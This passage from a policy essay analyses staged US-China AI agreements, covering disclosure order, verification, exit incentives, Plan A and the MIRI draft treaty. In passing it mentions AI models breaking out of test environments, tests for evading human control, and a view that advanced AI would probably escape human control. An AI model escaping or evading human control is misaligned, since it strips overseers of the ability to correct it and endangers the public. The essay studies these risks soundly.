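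Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent.

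Under these arrangements, each government would learn about the other's serious incidents and something about how the other tests models. Neither would have to declare its chips or sites, announce training runs or cap anything. The promise about military decisions is the only limit, and neither side can check from outside whether the other is keeping it, because an order looks the same whether an officer or a machine chose it. Public statements do not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

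Either country would gain almost nothing by leaving the agreement, so the order of steps hardly matters yet. But an alert can still reveal a capability. If A warns B that one of A's models has broken out of a test environment, B learns that A has a model that can do this.

### Safety work in parallel

The proposal closest to the existing dialogue comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Meanwhile, they would share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities and warnings about new threats. Binding agreements would be a bonus rather than a requirement.

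This is disclosure without limits, like Eisenhower's Open Skies, but it gives neither side much reason to leave the dialogue. A test that shows whether a model can evade human control is as useful to a country that stays as to one that quits. However, a test can also help a rival build the capability it measures. To find out whether a model can design a new pathogen, testers need tasks that lead up to designing one, and a developer could train a model on those tasks. Sheehan would probably share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. If A already used the technique and led B by 5%, sharing it would cut A's lead to about 3%.

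Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises. But American officials who spend days discussing a risk with Chinese officials can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about it. This is better evidence than a promise, because expertise is hard to fake. However, it does not show what a government intends, since a government can understand a risk well and still take it.

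Sheehan also wants to keep the talks separate from bargaining over chips, arguing that a country will not do safety work properly if it does it as a concession. That rules out most staged agreements, because they make one side's step depend on the other's. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough if the technology advances quickly.

### Advance notice of large training runs

Daley considers an agreement in which the two countries must declare every training run above a certain size before it starts and let monitors follow it. Daley offers this as a test case for thinking about verification, not as a blueprint. Companies would keep records of chip use that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run secretariat would compare some of these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match.

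The agreement would give each country a warning, without limiting how large or capable a model could be. Daley thinks both countries might want this if they expected to keep competing and neither expected a small lead to last.

Each notice reveals little, and a country that leaves stops receiving the other's notices, so both have a continuing reason to stay. There is also no last step. But the incentive to stay depends on how long a lead would last. Suppose the notices are worth 1 a year to each side, and both value each year at 0.9 of the year before. Staying is then worth 10. If B could hide a run and gain a lead worth 4 a year for two years, it would get 7.6, so it would do better to keep declaring. If the lead were permanent, hiding the run would be worth 40.

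The arrangement is weakest just before a run that could decide the race. Daley similarly argues that the leader has no reason to join if it expects a large lead to become permanent. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have provided information, in Daley's words, "not a warning". Daley therefore wants evidence during training, rapid challenges, and penalties that rise in steps, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

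Before any of this, Daley proposes that the two countries test monitoring tools in short cycles to learn what the tools can detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. The tests could start as separate national exercises or unofficial joint ones. They suit the start of a staged agreement because they can use dummy workloads, without exposing real ones.

### From transparency to a ban

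The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligence altogether. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sketches six stages that could lead to this halt, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation. The first four stages contain the disclosures and limits.

| Stage | What the United States and China reveal | What they limit |
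|---|---|---|
| **One** | Some data on chips and AI research | Certain uses of AI, and first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| **Two** | Yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, including capabilities, hardware, and data centre locations and capacities; advance notice of large training runs | Little beyond voluntary commitments |
| **Three** | How their chips behave under trial monitoring | Some commitments on safety, while they negotiate the main limits |
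| **Four** | Chip inventories and chip use, with access for inspectors | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and some AI research |

This order is close to the one that failed in the earlier worked example, where both parties disclosed everything before any limits applied. There, staying was worth 10 and leaving with complete knowledge was worth 15, so an agreement that starts with disclosure can hold only if the early disclosures contain less than two-thirds of the value of complete knowledge. The stage-two reports may stay below that threshold because they leave out algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

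A country that left at the end of stage three would have several years of reports and would have given up almost nothing. The country with the better-protected sites, like B with its two hundred data centres, would gain the most by leaving. A country that learned from the reports that it was far ahead might also decide it did not need the ban. Because the reports come before the negotiations over limits, the ratchet effect also gives both governments reason to report little.

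Stage four bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, must be in a monitored building. The treaty's technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered, so it is not a third party that inspects everything and reports only a verdict.

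Under the draft, inspectors could enter a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if every member of the executive council agreed. Since the United States and China would both sit on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Bernard Baruch objected to a similar veto in 1946. The draft partly makes up for the veto by allowing a country with credible evidence of a violation to act alone, with measures ranging from sanctions to military strikes.

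The draft also tries to lower exit value directly. A country that withdraws has to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the others may still attack it. A government that left in order to race would ignore these duties. The commentary more or less concedes this by citing North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rules also start only in stage four, after the map of data centres has been shared.

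### Chips first, then research

Plan A puts a limit between its two main disclosures. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction (*AI 2040*). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing ones, and then move them all to data centres that each side could audit. The supply comes first because only a few companies can design or make AI chips, so controlling it exposes little. By the plan's estimate, 98.5% of existing chips could be found from customer records, power use and similar evidence.

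New training pauses while the two governments negotiate longer-term rules, then resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency. In an interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo said that data centres that train models would publish everything they did, so that anyone could see how a model was made, while those that serve customers would stay private. Model weights would stay secret, so that hidden projects could not use the models to race ahead and terrorists could not remove the models' safeguards.

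Openness on this scale makes rules easy to enforce, because inspectors do not have to prove what a hidden computation did if every training run is public. Kokotajlo also expects safety research to go faster and outside scientists to notice dangerous methods that a small regulator would miss.

In the worked example, Plan A's order does better than opening everything at once. Suppose sites make up a third of what there is to know and research makes up the rest. After the parties declare their sites, the exit value is 5. If they open their research while the limits are fully in force, when knowledge is only 40% as useful as it was originally, the exit value rises to 6, still well below the value of staying, which is 10. If they had opened their research before the halt, the exit value would have been 15.

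But the research is opened when training resumes, and the limits are looser by then. If the knowledge still had 80% of its original usefulness, exit value would be 12 and the agreement would fail. The break-even point is 67%. The knowledge becomes more useful as the stock of chips grows, which is one reason the authors want data centres that a rival can destroy.

The hidden 1.5% of chips would also become more useful, because a secret project could apply the published methods to its own models. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that such a project would still need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate sets a rough limit on how long the plan can safely last.

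### Inspectors inside the companies

According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. A proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection would put human inspectors inside AI companies without waiting for new technology. The draft treaty would similarly give inspectors continuous physical access to chips from the start.

Speed is an advantage when the response window is shrinking, but the faster approach exposes more. An inspector who can talk to researchers and walk through the offices could learn a good deal in a week about how a company trains its models, while a network tap that records only hashes reveals nothing about it.

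Inspectors see so much as soon as they arrive that the largest disclosure effectively happens that day. If they arrive before a limit takes effect, disclosure comes first, and the follower has more to gain by leaving the agreement because its inspectors have already been inside the more advanced companies. Stopping training on the day they arrive is much safer. Using inspectors from a third country would also reduce the direct transfer of knowledge, provided both sides trusted that country to keep secrets.

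### Why would the leader agree?

Plan A requires more of the leader than any other proposal. The United States has better AI models than China, and total research transparency would give China the methods behind them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, and that these concessions are the most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman concludes that verification cannot create a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. The paper proposing the draft treaty acknowledges that it too would give up the American lead.

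Kokotajlo has answered this in several ways, most fully in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says the United States would lose its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power, part of which the agreement would lock in. He calls the sharing of methods a serious concession to China and is willing to change the terms if Americans want more in return.

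Kokotajlo also questions how much the lead is worth. He thinks that under present conditions advanced AI would probably escape human control, in which case the winner of the race would gain nothing. Even if the United States kept control, a small group of Americans might end up with all the power. A president and the head of an AI company might fight for control, and whoever won, most people in the government and the companies would be outside the winning group. Other countries might also go to war to avoid being left behind.

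How well these replies work depends on how dangerous the leader thinks a race would be. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100, and the leader, A, has an 80% chance of winning them all in a race that doesn't end in catastrophe. A catastrophe leaves nothing for anyone. An agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe to 10% and splits the benefits equally, so it is worth 45 to each side. A prefers the agreement only if it thinks a race has more than about a 44% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the agreement gives A 60% of the benefits, that threshold drops to 32.5%.

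Kokotajlo's estimate is well above both figures, but many officials would put the risk much lower. An official in A who put it at 20% would expect 64 from a race and so want at least 71% of the benefits. B would expect only 16 and accept as little as 18%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But if B believed it had an even chance of winning, no split would satisfy both sides, because B would want at least 44% while A still wanted at least 71%.

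Chinese leaders may well believe this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. A rising country with these strengths might not think it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid decline. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually does. This is true, but the difficulty in the example is that each side believes it is ahead. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably do think time is on their side and are unlikely to want a deal until they change their minds.

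The order of steps creates a further difficulty, because A would publish its methods early and could not take them back, while its larger share of computing power would have to last for a decade. If A's methods raised B's chance of winning a race from 20% to 40%, and the risk of catastrophe stayed at 20%, B would insist on at least 36% of the benefits instead of 18%, and A would settle for 53% instead of 71%. B could then reopen the terms without breaking any promise. The locked-in advantage that Kokotajlo offers the leader is therefore worth more if it is in place, and hard to reverse, before the research opens.

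A would also have to consider the risk of giving away its methods for an agreement that does not last. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis estimates about a 48% chance that the plan will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

The leader gives up less than these calculations suggest if its methods would have leaked anyway. In Gan's calibration, most of the follower's initial progress already comes from the leader. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because slowing American research would also slow Chinese research. This is a strong opening step in that it reveals nothing and the United States could reverse it, but it would not gain much time. The paper containing the draft treaty estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six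 months.

A crisis might change the leader's calculation more than any argument. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies. Kokotajlo says that players representing the United States and China have often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late. These games are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but they suggest that a plan for a hurried agreement could be useful.

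### Rules that the parties settle later

Even a leader that accepted the exchange would not know what rules it was agreeing to. Plan A describes in detail how countries would see each other's research, but says little about how they would decide what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a scene that the plan sets in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress, visible to the whole world, on AI that keeps learning after its release. This frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The two presidents shout and bargain until China agrees to ban the technique if the United States does too.

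The critic objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, and that without a procedure governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to each other. One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that openness with unstructured bargaining was still better than the present situation.

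The scene also shows the ratchet effect. The Chinese company loses its discovery because it had to publish early results, so the next company to find something promising has reason to describe it as dull, or to try it first on chips that nobody audits. Companies would hide less if they knew in advance which kinds of result could lead to a ban and whether they would receive anything in return.

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, outside settlement of disputes, and fixed periods for withdrawal. The early measures could include notices, visits to declared civilian data centres, and shared tests for catastrophic capabilities, with some relief from export controls in return. This fits Watson's models, in which parties that doubt each other start small, but it conflicts with Sheehan's advice on chips because it would trade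 relief from export controls for safety work.

### How doubt feeds demands for access

In all of the proposals that rely on monitoring, the data that one party uses to check compliance can also reveal the other's progress, and this problem gets worse as the parties try to solve it. Suppose B sends A monthly figures on chip use at each of its data centres. A's analysts combine them with satellite images, power readings and job advertisements, and work out when B will finish its next model. B finds out and switches to quarterly totals for the whole country. A can no longer rule out a secret run of several weeks, and its legislators demand inspections. Inspections would expose more than the monthly figures did, so B refuses or restricts them, and A's doubts grow.

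Daley describes a loop in which B shares less data because it fears leakage, the missing data makes A doubtful, and A demands more access. Better AI speeds up the loop because A can infer more from the same data, and B has to consider what A's future systems might extract from records A has kept.

People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can exploit doubt about whether cheating would be detected. During the test-ban negotiations, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how easily a country could dig one in secret. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. An opponent of an AI agreement could make the same argument about training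 runs hidden by spreading them over many small sites.

Daley proposes slowing the loop with monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected side check what the other side has collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such other information in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile government. Daley also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test possible ways of cheating and publish how likely each is to succeed, without explaining how to carry it out. A side that demanded more access would then need evidence to support its demand.

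For a staged agreement, this means that before A and B exchange any data, they should agree on how much doubt they will tolerate. If they wait, each new disclosure can become a reason to ask for the next. Plan A avoids much of this loop more drastically, since a country that has published its research no longer has to worry about inspectors finding it. The loop would remain for data centres that serve customers, because those data centres stay private.

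### Capabilities that a description gives away

The proposals differ most over what states should describe. A description of a training method may be all that B needs to use the method, whereas B could learn that A has 5 million chips and still have to build or buy its own.

| What A declares | What B can do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of chips** | Judge A's strength and press for deeper cuts | Until A adds or removes many chips |
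| **Data centre locations** | Choose targets for attack, sabotage or spying | As long as the buildings are in use |
| **Date and size of a training run** | Estimate A's pace and time its own runs | Until A releases the model or changes its plans |
| **Results of capability tests** | Learn what is possible and where to direct research | Until B has reached the same level |
| **Algorithms and training methods** | Copy them, if it has enough chips and data | Until better methods replace them |
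| **Model weights** | Run the model itself | Until newer models overtake it |

Chip counts are therefore among the safer things to declare, apart from their effect on bargaining, as are the locations of sites the other side has already photographed. None of the proposals would have either country give up model weights, and the draft treaty's early stages also exclude algorithms. Only Plan A would open algorithms to everyone.

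Some methods are easier to share than others. A researcher can explain a new model architecture in a few pages, but a library of thousands of training exercises, or software that engineers have adapted to one type of chip, is much harder to pass on in a report. A could describe the library or the software in general terms without helping B very much, while even a short summary of the architecture might be enough to help B. An agreement that treats all "research" as one category would not account for this difference.

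Test results fall between chips and algorithms. A could report that its best model can break into a well-defended computer network without revealing how it trained the model. But B would then know that current methods can produce this ability, and could stop spending money on approaches that seemed less promising. If A also shared the test, B could use it to measure its own progress. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November could therefore reveal more than the existing dialogue's modest terms suggest, if the two sides share the tests themselves and not just general procedures.
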